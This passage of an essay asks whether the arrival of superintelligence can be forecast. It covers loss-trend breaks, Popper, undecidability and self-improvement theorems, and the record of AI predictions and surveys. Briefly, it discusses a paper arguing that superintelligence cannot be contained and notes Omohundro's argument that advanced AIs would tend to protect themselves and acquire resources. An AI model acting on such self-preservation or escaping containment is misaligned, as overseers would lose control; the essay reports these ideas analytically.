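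But the straight line makes progress look steadier than it was. Most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone who had extrapolated from the first two models would have expected far too much of the next few.

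### When a trend breaks

After February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast as before. Other ways of fitting the trend give about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one, so anyone who extended the old trend in January 2026 was badly wrong by the summer.

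Popper warned against treating a trend as a law. A law of nature holds everywhere, whereas a trend continues only while the conditions that produce it last. His example was population growth, which could continue for centuries and then change within a decade. The blog post *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies his criticism to futurists who base predictions of a singularity on "exponential laws". It objects only to presenting those predictions as science. The criticism is fair when someone treats a curve as a law, but it has less force against a forecaster who gives a range of dates and explains what would change it.

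It is less clear that an unforeseeable discovery caused the break. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up, first by applying delayed improvements and then by using computing power it had not been able to exploit before. One of OpenAI's leaders described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

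If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers could have predicted that the loss would soon fall faster, and outsiders were surprised because they lacked facts that other people already had. The break would then show that extrapolation is risky, but it would not be a good example of Popper's argument, which is about facts that nobody could have had.

Results from Anthropic fit this explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), includes Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If Anthropic had not stalled, it would have had less catching up to do. The two companies use different test data, so the curves are not directly comparable.

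Part of the break may also be measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the curve's shape. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and a comparison that ignored this would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger.

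### What the loss leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not be enough to predict what machines can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, such as solving a problem correctly.

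A change in methods can speed up progress on one measure and leave another almost unchanged. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four measures of capability around the time companies began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in that period. According to Techkoll, the reverse happened in 2026, when the loss broke from its trend but two broad indices of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which can improve test results even when the loss barely changes.

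Even where loss and capability change together, people have struggled to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 has the same limitation. At the 2026 rate, a company whose best model had a loss of 0.76 would enter that range in less than five months, but what its models could do then is an open question.

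Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. McDonough points out that Marx, by describing the faults of capitalism, helped capitalists correct them and so avoid the revolution he predicted. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to encourage AI companies to agree on limits. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. If companies did this, the loss could stop falling for a reason that nobody could have predicted from the curve. Forecasters can allow for such reactions, as central banks do when they publish inflation forecasts, but they then have to predict politics as well as technology.

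### Forecasting around a missing idea

Popper's argument rules out deriving the date of superintelligence from a law of history, and it rules out certainty about any date that depends on discoveries nobody has made. It counts equally against people who are certain that superintelligence will never arrive, unless they can show that something already known forbids it. Otherwise they would have to know that no future researcher will find the missing ideas. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

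The argument does not rule out assigning probabilities, even to events that may need a new idea. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that current methods are enough for superintelligence, and that if they are, superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. If current methods are not enough, this person thinks one more idea is needed, which would take 20 years to find on average and which engineers could use almost immediately. The chance of finding it within 20 years is then about 63 per cent. The overall chance of superintelligence within 20 years is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 72 per cent.

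All of these inputs can be disputed. The figure of 20 years is especially hard to defend, because nobody knows how difficult an unknown idea will be to find. If the average were 100 years, the chance of finding it within 20 years would be 18 per cent, and the overall chance would fall to 49 per cent. Evidence about whether current methods are enough would reduce this uncertainty, and researchers can collect it without guessing what the missing idea is.

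## What undecidability theorems prove about intelligent machines

Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions correctly for every program, and intelligent machines run programs. New evidence can't overturn these proofs, though it can change what people believe about a missing idea. If whether a singularity will come were one of these unanswerable questions, no amount of AI research would produce a general method for answering it.

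### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Every program either finishes or runs forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will finish, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number will not. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. One example is a program that works through all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and all exponents *n* above 2, and stops if it finds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. It never stops, but proving this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

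The halting problem asks for a single algorithm that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Running the program settles the question only if it finishes, because otherwise you wait forever without finding out. The claim "superintelligence will exist some day" therefore has the same logical form as "this program will finish some day".

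In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose somebody had a method for telling whether any given program correctly adds two numbers. They could find out whether another program, P, halts by writing a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then adds the two numbers it was given, and applying the method to it. The new program adds correctly if P halts, but never gets as far as adding if P runs forever. The method would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

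Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether the program is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

The theorem rules out a single test that works for every program, though people often misread it as a claim about individual programs. Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that it makes it impossible to test whether an arbitrarily chosen program is very intelligent, which is right if "arbitrarily chosen" means that one test has to work for every program. The theorem doesn't rule out deciding the matter for a particular program, as the physicist Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*.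 Engineers can prove that the program in a pocket calculator adds correctly, for example, and Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

### A perfect test for improvements

Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that make better machines, so a theorem about improvement bears more directly on whether a singularity will come than one about addition. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that proposes changes to its own program, and an automatic test that approves or rejects each change. They prove that no test that always finishes can approve every improvement and nothing else.

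The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. A new program is an improvement if it scores higher than the old one.

1. Suppose that some test always finishes, and approves a new program exactly when it is an improvement.
2. Let the old program be one that outputs 0. It scores 0, so any replacement that outputs 1 is an improvement.
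3. Write a new program that runs the test on itself, as a proposed replacement for the old one. If the test approves, the new program outputs 0. If the test rejects, it outputs 1.
4. Suppose the test approves the new program. The new program then outputs 0, so the test has approved something that is not an improvement.
5. Suppose the test rejects the new program. The new program then outputs 1, so the test has rejected a genuine improvement.
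6. The test is wrong in both cases, so no such test exists.

The third step needs a program that can refer to its own code. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist. Programmers write simple ones, including programs that print their own complete text.

The proof also assumes that the test always finishes. Suppose we drop this assumption and use a test that runs the new program and approves it if it outputs 1. The contrary program from step 3 begins by running the test, which runs the program, which runs the test again, and so on forever. The program never outputs anything, so it scores 0. The test makes no mistake, because it never approves the program, but it also never returns a verdict.

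Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, derive a similar result directly from Rice's theorem. But Moser and colleagues also rule out some weaker alternatives. A test that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every proposal can't exist either, because a computer could work through all the possible coin flips and take the majority verdict. Nor can there be a search that always finds an improvement when a list of proposals contains one. They have checked the main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

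A test can avoid ever approving a bad change by rejecting everything, or avoid ever missing a good one by approving everything, but no test can guarantee both. A more useful compromise is the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which changes its own code only after finding a proof that the change will help. If its axioms are sound, it never makes a change for the worse, but it misses infinitely many improvements because it can't prove they would help.

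### What a time limit changes

The difficulty disappears if the number of proposals and the running time are both limited. Suppose the system makes 100 proposals and has a million steps to produce each one. The test runs each new program for at most a million steps and scores it 0 if it hasn't finished by then. Including a run of the old program, this takes at most about 201 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Moser and colleagues prove that such a search always finishes, picks only programs that raise the score, and always finds an improvement if the proposals include one.

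The contrary program is no longer a problem. To do the opposite of what the search decides, it would have to run the search within its own limit of a million steps. But the search includes running the contrary program for up to a million steps, so the program runs out of time and scores 0.

This guarantee covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues show how far that score can differ from the true one. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its timed score is 0. Each update then makes the program fast at one more task but unable to do another.

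| Updates | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The timed score rises with every update while the program gets worse, so a developer who trusted the score would approve all five. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline, so this is a practical measurement problem, much less serious than undecidability.

AI developers always work with limited time and a limited number of proposals, so a perfect search for timed improvements is possible in principle, though it may require more resources than they have.

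### Whether superintelligence is a decidable trait

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues from the theory of the halting problem that no method could guarantee the containment of every possible superintelligent program. In a reply, Fox disputes that Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell which programs are superintelligent.

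Fox divides the traits of machines into semantic and syntactic ones, and Rice's theorem applies only to the semantic ones. A trait is semantic if it depends only on the machine's outputs, and syntactic otherwise. For example, "correctly adds two numbers" is semantic, but "adds two numbers in under a second" is syntactic, because a slow machine and a fast one can give the same answers.

Fox conjectures that intelligence involves a time limit. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, however good the answers were. He is more confident that superintelligence does, because a superintelligent machine has to beat people at tasks that require speed, such as very fast chess. Any trait with a time limit is syntactic, since a programmer can add pointless loops to any program until it is too slow, without changing its outputs.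 If Fox is right, Rice's theorem does not show that superintelligence is undecidable.

Superintelligence may still be undecidable. No algorithm can recognise the syntactic trait "is longer than 100 lines and finishes on every input", because anyone could add blank lines to a short program and then use the algorithm to find out whether that program always finishes. Fox also proves that an undecidable semantic trait stays undecidable when it is widened to include a finite number of exceptional machines, because an algorithm could look up the exceptions in a list. He concludes that the question will stay open until somebody defines intelligence more precisely.

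Whether superintelligence is decidable depends on how it is defined. Suppose a machine counts as superintelligent if it gets at least 9,900 questions right on a test of 10,000 specified questions, with an hour for each. Superintelligence is then decidable, because anyone can run the machine on every question and count the correct answers, which would take at most 417 days on one computer. But if a machine has to answer every possible question of some kind within a time limit, there are infinitely many questions, and no amount of testing can cover them all. A resolution criterion for a forecast has to be more like the 10,000-question test. That test may be a bad measure of intelligence, since a machine could pass by storing the answers, but this objection is to the definition and has nothing to do with undecidability.

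The theorems place one limit on machines. Fox argues that, as far as physicists know, no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. If so, no machine, however intelligent, will ever solve the halting problem for all programs, and neither will people if they are subject to the same physics.

### From classes of programs to one event

Someone might use these theorems to argue that no algorithm can tell whether superintelligence will arrive. The argument would be that superintelligence will arrive only if machines keep improving, and that no algorithm can always tell whether a change is an improvement.

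The conclusion is false if "no algorithm can tell" has its strict meaning, because either "always print yes" or "always print no" is a correct algorithm for any single yes-or-no question that has an answer. Similarly, for any finite list of such questions, there is a program that prints the correct answers, even if nobody can identify it. Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable, because no program is long enough to contain a separate answer to every question.

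This is a poor reason for optimism, because a question can be decidable even though nobody can ever confirm which algorithm answers it correctly. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, gives an example from physics. A grid of particles is "frustration-free" if one state of the whole grid gives every pair of neighbours its lowest possible energy. The problem is to determine whether this holds for grids of every size. Shiraishi proves that for each type of particle, classified by how many basic states it has, there is a size at which a single check settles the question for all sizes. So an algorithm exists for each type. But no algorithm can work out the right size for every type, and for some types the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove that any particular size is large enough.

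Individual questions in an undecidable class can still be easy to answer, just as it is easy to see that a countdown from ten will finish. A defender of the argument therefore can't show that the arrival question is undecidable by placing it in an infinite class, such as whether each possible civilisation will build superintelligence, even though that class may well be undecidable. *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* (2025) goes further by treating undecidability as a general constraint on complex systems that spreads from a whole system into its parts. It can't spread to every part, because a computer's clock is predictable even though no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether a computer with unlimited memory will finish running it.

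The argument is also flawed because a machine could improve itself without being able to recognise every improvement. Natural selection produced eyes and brains without a perfect test for good mutations. Moser and colleagues write that their theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur", and Zhang and colleagues likewise think such limits constrain self-improvement without ruling it out.

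An imperfect test of proposed changes can be enough to improve a system. Suppose that 20 out of 100 proposed changes would each make the system 1 per cent better and the other 80 would each make it 1 per cent worse. A test that approves half of the good changes and a tenth of the bad ones lets through 10 good changes and 8 bad ones, so the system ends up about 2 per cent better. With a different mixture of proposals, the same test could make the system worse, so the quality of tests matters a great deal. But engineers can measure that quality and improve it.

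Yampolskiy offers a more direct argument against self-improvement. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then changes its own code and solves it. He argues that the change was part of the program's solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't. In his words, a system that can produce a more intelligent one "would already be as capable".

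This is true only if "able to solve a problem" means able to solve it eventually, after any amount of learning and rebuilding. By that definition, a newborn who will become a surgeon can already remove an appendix. People who ask whether machines will become more intelligent usually want to know what a machine can do now, in a reasonable time, and that can improve without contradiction.

Yampolskiy also mentions Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent mathematical system of a certain strength can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that relied on such a system could not fully certify a successor that used the same one, which matters to anyone who wants a guarantee that the successor will be safe. But human engineers have built better machines without ever having a proof that their own reasoning is sound.

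### An undecidable question about matter

Questions in physics can be undecidable, as can questions about software. The spectral gap of a system of many particles is the energy it needs to move from its lowest energy level to the next. A system is "gapped" if this energy stays above some fixed positive amount however large the system becomes, and "gapless" if a continuous range of energies begins immediately above the lowest. The difference strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures.

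*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can tell, from a description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether a system is gapped or gapless. For every whole number *n*, the proof constructs interactions between particles on a square grid that encode a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, with *n* as its input. The system is gapped if the computer halts and gapless if it runs forever. An algorithm for the spectral gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

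They also proved that for some particular systems, the axioms of mathematics do not settle the question either way. This result is closer to what people may mean when they call the singularity undecidable, because a single statement can be independent of the axioms.

Shiraishi's version of the technique uses a program that searches through everything the standard axioms of mathematics can prove and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, but the axioms can't prove this. If they could, they would prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. If this program is built into a grid of particles, the axioms can't prove how the grid behaves either.

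These results concern systems of unlimited size. For a grid of any fixed size, a computer could in principle calculate the energies and find the gap, although the calculation might take far too long. Many particular systems are also easier than the general problem, and Cubitt and colleagues mention several that physicists have proved to be gapped or gapless.

If the laws of nature are deterministic and computable, a finite calculation could in principle settle a forecast with a deadline. Suppose that a set of axioms described those laws and the present state of the world exactly, and defined superintelligence by a test that a computer could carry out. Someone could then calculate the history of the world step by step until the end of 2100 and see whether superintelligence appeared. The calculation would be a proof, so the answer could not be independent of those axioms. If the laws involve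 chance, the axioms might leave the answer open, but only in the way that they leave open the result of tomorrow's coin toss.

Under these assumptions, when the question sets no date, "never" is the only answer that could be true and unprovable. If superintelligence will exist some day, a long enough calculation would prove it. If it will never exist, there might be no proof, just as there may be no proof that a certain program never halts. A true "never" could be unprovable only if the world can keep entering new states forever. A deterministic world with a finite number of possible states would eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so a finite calculation would cover everything that could ever happen.

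### When the only way to know is to wait

The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility fits the question of whether a singularity will come better than undecidability does. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no substantially quicker way to find out what it will do than to carry out every step.

The days of the week are a reducible process, because you can work out which day it will be in a million days without counting through them. A million divided by seven leaves a remainder of one, so if today is Saturday, that day will be a Sunday.

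Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which produces a pattern of black and white cells one row at a time. The first row is white except for one black cell. In later rows, the colour of each cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. If the cell directly above and its right neighbour are both white, the new cell copies the colour of the left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. The rule is simple, but the colours in the middle column look random. Wolfram suspects that there is no way to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row with much less work than calculating the rows before it.

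The question is still decidable, because a computer can calculate a million rows and check. Irreducibility only means that there is no shortcut. If the history of technology is irreducible in the same way, people can't work out long before 2100 whether superintelligence will have arrived by then, but those alive at the time will be able to find out. People can't avoid the wait by simulating their own world in full, for much the same reasons that Popper's machine can't fully predict itself.

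Yampolskiy suggests that a self-improving system might be irreducible, in which case it could not predict its thoughts without first thinking them. That may be true of its exact thoughts, and his later proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions also concerns such details. But the arrival of superintelligence is a coarser fact, and people can sometimes predict coarser facts, as Israeli and Goldenfeld found with their grid-based programs. In the first million rows of Rule 30, the middle cell is black about half the time. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably give a 50 per cent chance that the middle cell of some later row would be black, without calculating the rows in between.

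Nobody has shown that the arrival of superintelligence is irreducible. The claim is plausible for anything that depends on the exact order of discoveries, but less plausible if many different routes lead to the same result. Similarly, we can predict that water poured onto a hillside will end up in the valley without working out the complicated path it takes.

### What a real proof would need

To prove that the arrival question is undecidable in the strict sense, a mathematician would need all of the following:

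1. a mathematical definition of superintelligence;
2. an infinite class of possible worlds, each with a finite description and with no limit on time or memory;
3. a recipe that turns any program into one of these worlds, such that superintelligence arises there if and only if the program halts.

Suppose that superintelligence is possible, and that a civilisation knows how to build it but has a law against doing so until a certain computer program halts. The civilisation lasts forever, always obeys the law and builds superintelligence as soon as the law allows. It will therefore build superintelligence if and only if the program halts. We can imagine such a civilisation for every program, so no algorithm can correctly predict what all of them will do.

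This proves that the arrival question is undecidable for possible civilisations in general. The same proof also shows that no algorithm can tell, for every possible civilisation, whether it will ever bake a cake, but that doesn't make it hard to predict that somebody will bake one tomorrow.

A proof about our own world would have to show that it is one of the hard cases. To prove independence, someone would need to start from an exact description of the laws of nature and the present state of the world, and show that superintelligence will arise if and only if something like a search for a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics eventually succeeds. Nothing known about AI suggests such a connection. Its developers need chips, electricity and new ideas, none of which depends on whether those axioms are consistent.

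## How predictions about machine intelligence have fared

No known theorem rules out forecasting superintelligence, but such forecasts may still be unreliable. One way to judge them is to compare earlier predictions of intelligent machines, which date back to at least 1950, with what happened.

### Dates that have passed

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Nobody built one |
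| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | Too early; in 1998 he changed the date to 2040 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Right about 2005; four years remain |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 | Still open |

Moravec was right only about hardware. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power years before 2010, but nobody knew how to program them to think.

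The failed predictions in the table all gave dates that were too early. Until superintelligence arrives, a prediction of its date can fail only in this way, so these failures don't by themselves show that forecasters are too optimistic. A 1990 prediction that it would arrive in 2150 might be more than a century too late, and nobody could know yet.

Some cautious forecasts have done better. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in 1972 among people attending lectures at University College London. Most thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, and nobody had built it by 2022.

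### Ninety-five predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the internet for predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a time for human-level AI to arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and analysed them in a 2012 paper. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh summarised the results in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

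The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 years for non-experts, excluding dates after 2100. More than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. This pattern held for experts, non-experts and predictions that had already failed. The data did not support a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

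Research on expertise suggests why the experts did no better. People develop good judgement when they repeat similar tasks and soon find out whether they were right. A chess player learns from each game within hours, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a lifetime for the result.

A good forecaster could keep predicting a date about 20 years away, even though this looks like guesswork. In the earlier example of a missing idea that takes 20 years to find on average, the expected wait is still 20 years after a decade without success, so the forecaster should give the same answer. But after 60 years without success, the forecaster should suspect that the idea is harder to find, because the chance of searching that long would be only about 5 per cent if the average really were 20 years.

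The data are also limited because people who publish predictions may have different opinions from colleagues who don't, and many of the original statements were too vague to convert into a single year with any confidence.

### Five famous cases

Armstrong and his co-authors then examined five well-known predictions in detail, trying to judge each by what people knew when it was made.

In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. This was far too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues argue that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory,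 and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They had often solved hard problems by starting with simple models, and their proposal divided this one into sensible parts. Computers were already doing calculations that only very skilled people could do. Nobody yet knew that tasks people find easy, like understanding a sentence, can be much harder to program than tasks they find difficult.

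The organisers should still have been less confident. Rochester's computer had fewer than 74,000 bits of memory, so anyone who expected to reproduce intelligence on such machines was assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary. It was not obvious in 1955 whether this assumption was correct.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no such expertise. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and AI*, he ridiculed the field and predicted that its early successes would lead to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He thought computers would struggle with the ambiguity of human language. Armstrong and his co-authors consider these predictions astonishingly good for 1965, although Dreyfus went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be close to their limits. A careful reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to trust the computer scientists over Dreyfus, but would have been wrong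 about the next few decades.

How these predictions look also depends on when we judge them. In 2014 Armstrong and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Digital computers now use language fluently and help to improve AI. It now seems that Dreyfus underestimated what digital computers could eventually do, and that the Dartmouth group's main mistake was about how long the work would take.

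John Searle imagined following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he couldn't read, and concluded that a computer could give all the right answers without understanding them. This Chinese room argument seems to make no prediction, but Armstrong and his co-authors drew one from the intuition behind it. If understanding helps with conversation and only brain-like things can understand, a team that builds an AI from brain-like components should be more likely to pass Turing's test than a team that programs an ordinary computer. In 2014, they thought it was too early to judge this. Since then, programs on ordinary chips have become good enough at conversation for people to mistake them for humans, which counts against the prediction. This doesn't refute Searle, because he never claimed that such programs were impossible.

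The fifth case was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. It included no date. Armstrong and his co-authors thought it worked better as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what would happen.

### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil made enough predictions for people to score his accuracy. Armstrong and his co-authors took the predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and divided them into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, working in random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

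| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

The first two rows add up to 42 per cent, or 48 per cent excluding the assessments that reached no verdict. Armstrong and his co-authors found this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. Someone who makes only easy predictions, such as that the sun will rise, can score 100 per cent without knowing much about the future.

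Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned gave him a score of 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. The difference is too large to come from a few borderline cases, and it shows how much a forecaster's record can depend on who marks it. Armstrong and his co-authors took it as a sign that Kurzweil did not learn well from his mistakes. They recommended paying more attention to his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, than to his personal judgement.

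They also tested Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The law covers biological evolution as well as technology, but a meteor impact could have delayed evolution by millions of years. It is much harder to imagine a modern industrial civilisation in which computers did not improve exponentially, so the trend in computing deserves more trust than the broader law.

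### What AI researchers expect

Surveys don't have to rely on people who choose to publish predictions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports polls from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a much larger survey, carried out in the autumn of 2023. The survey went to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) took part. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent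 chance by 2047.

The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of beating them at every task, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years.

In a similar survey in 2022, the 50 per cent date was 2060, so it moved 13 years closer in one year. Over the previous six years it had moved only one year closer, from 2061 to 2060. The 2023 survey followed the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were an obvious reason to expect faster progress.

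Grace and her colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. The two dates make little sense together, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap.

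Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would not suffer major disruption. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and the occupations hardest to automate. Thinking about a surgeon's work may remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Whatever caused the difference, at least one of the two dates must be badly wrong.

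Smaller changes to the question also affected the answers. When respondents chose the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, their answers implied a wait of 17 years. When others estimated the chance for particular years, the implied wait was 34 years. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The 13-year shift is more informative than either date because it compares answers to the same question.

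### Ignorance or learning

When people change a forecast, they may have learned something or may just be guessing again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers from a 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their 50 per cent date moved from 2062 to 2076. AI had improved a great deal in those three years, so it is hard to see what evidence would justify a 14-year delay. This suggests that a shift of about that size can be mostly noise.

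The 2023 shift looks more like learning, since the forecasts moved in the direction of the evidence. But for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the researchers moved their expected dates only one year earlier on average, a much smaller change than for human-level AI.

Some of those narrower forecasts now have outcomes. In 2023 the researchers thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize, but it took about three. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In 2014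 Armstrong and his co-authors had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule, because it needed new insight and not just hard work.

So experts can also be far too pessimistic. Anyone who dismisses AI forecasts as mere hype has to explain why the people closest to the field expected progress decades later than it came. But their error does not show that superintelligence will also come early, because mathematical problems have clear answers that a computer can check, unlike much other intellectual work.

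We can also use this outcome to compare forecasters. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave about an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave about 30 per cent. The squared error is 0.04 for a forecast of 81 per cent and 0.49 for a forecast of 30 per cent, so the first group did much better.

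This doesn't yet support strong conclusions. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true early, but it can't fail until 2040. Scoring such forecasts early therefore captures successes before failures, which favors people who expect fast progress. The fairest comparison has to wait for the deadline or use questions with short deadlines.

### Forecasts without results

This problem is worse for forecasts of human-level AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for RAND, a research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. The review points out that nobody can have a track record of predicting an event that happens once and has not happened yet. A forecaster may predict next year's AI test scores very accurately and still be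 bad at predicting when AI will match people's general abilities.

The review also finds that many apparent disagreements come from different definitions. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 can both be right, because companies may take years to use what laboratories have built. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the site's definition is easier to satisfy than many others.

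Sarma and colleagues think it is significant that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This is some evidence, but it would be stronger if the methods were independent. The people who use them read the same news and often one another's work, so they could all be making the same mistake.

Forecasts can defeat themselves, as Marx's may have done, but they can also help to bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not match the predicted pace. The American chip industry used the law as a baseline for its plans. If investors build data centres because they expect superintelligence, their spending may help to make the forecast come true. The forecast would still be accurate, but it would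 be weaker evidence that the forecaster understood technology.

### Announcing the singularity

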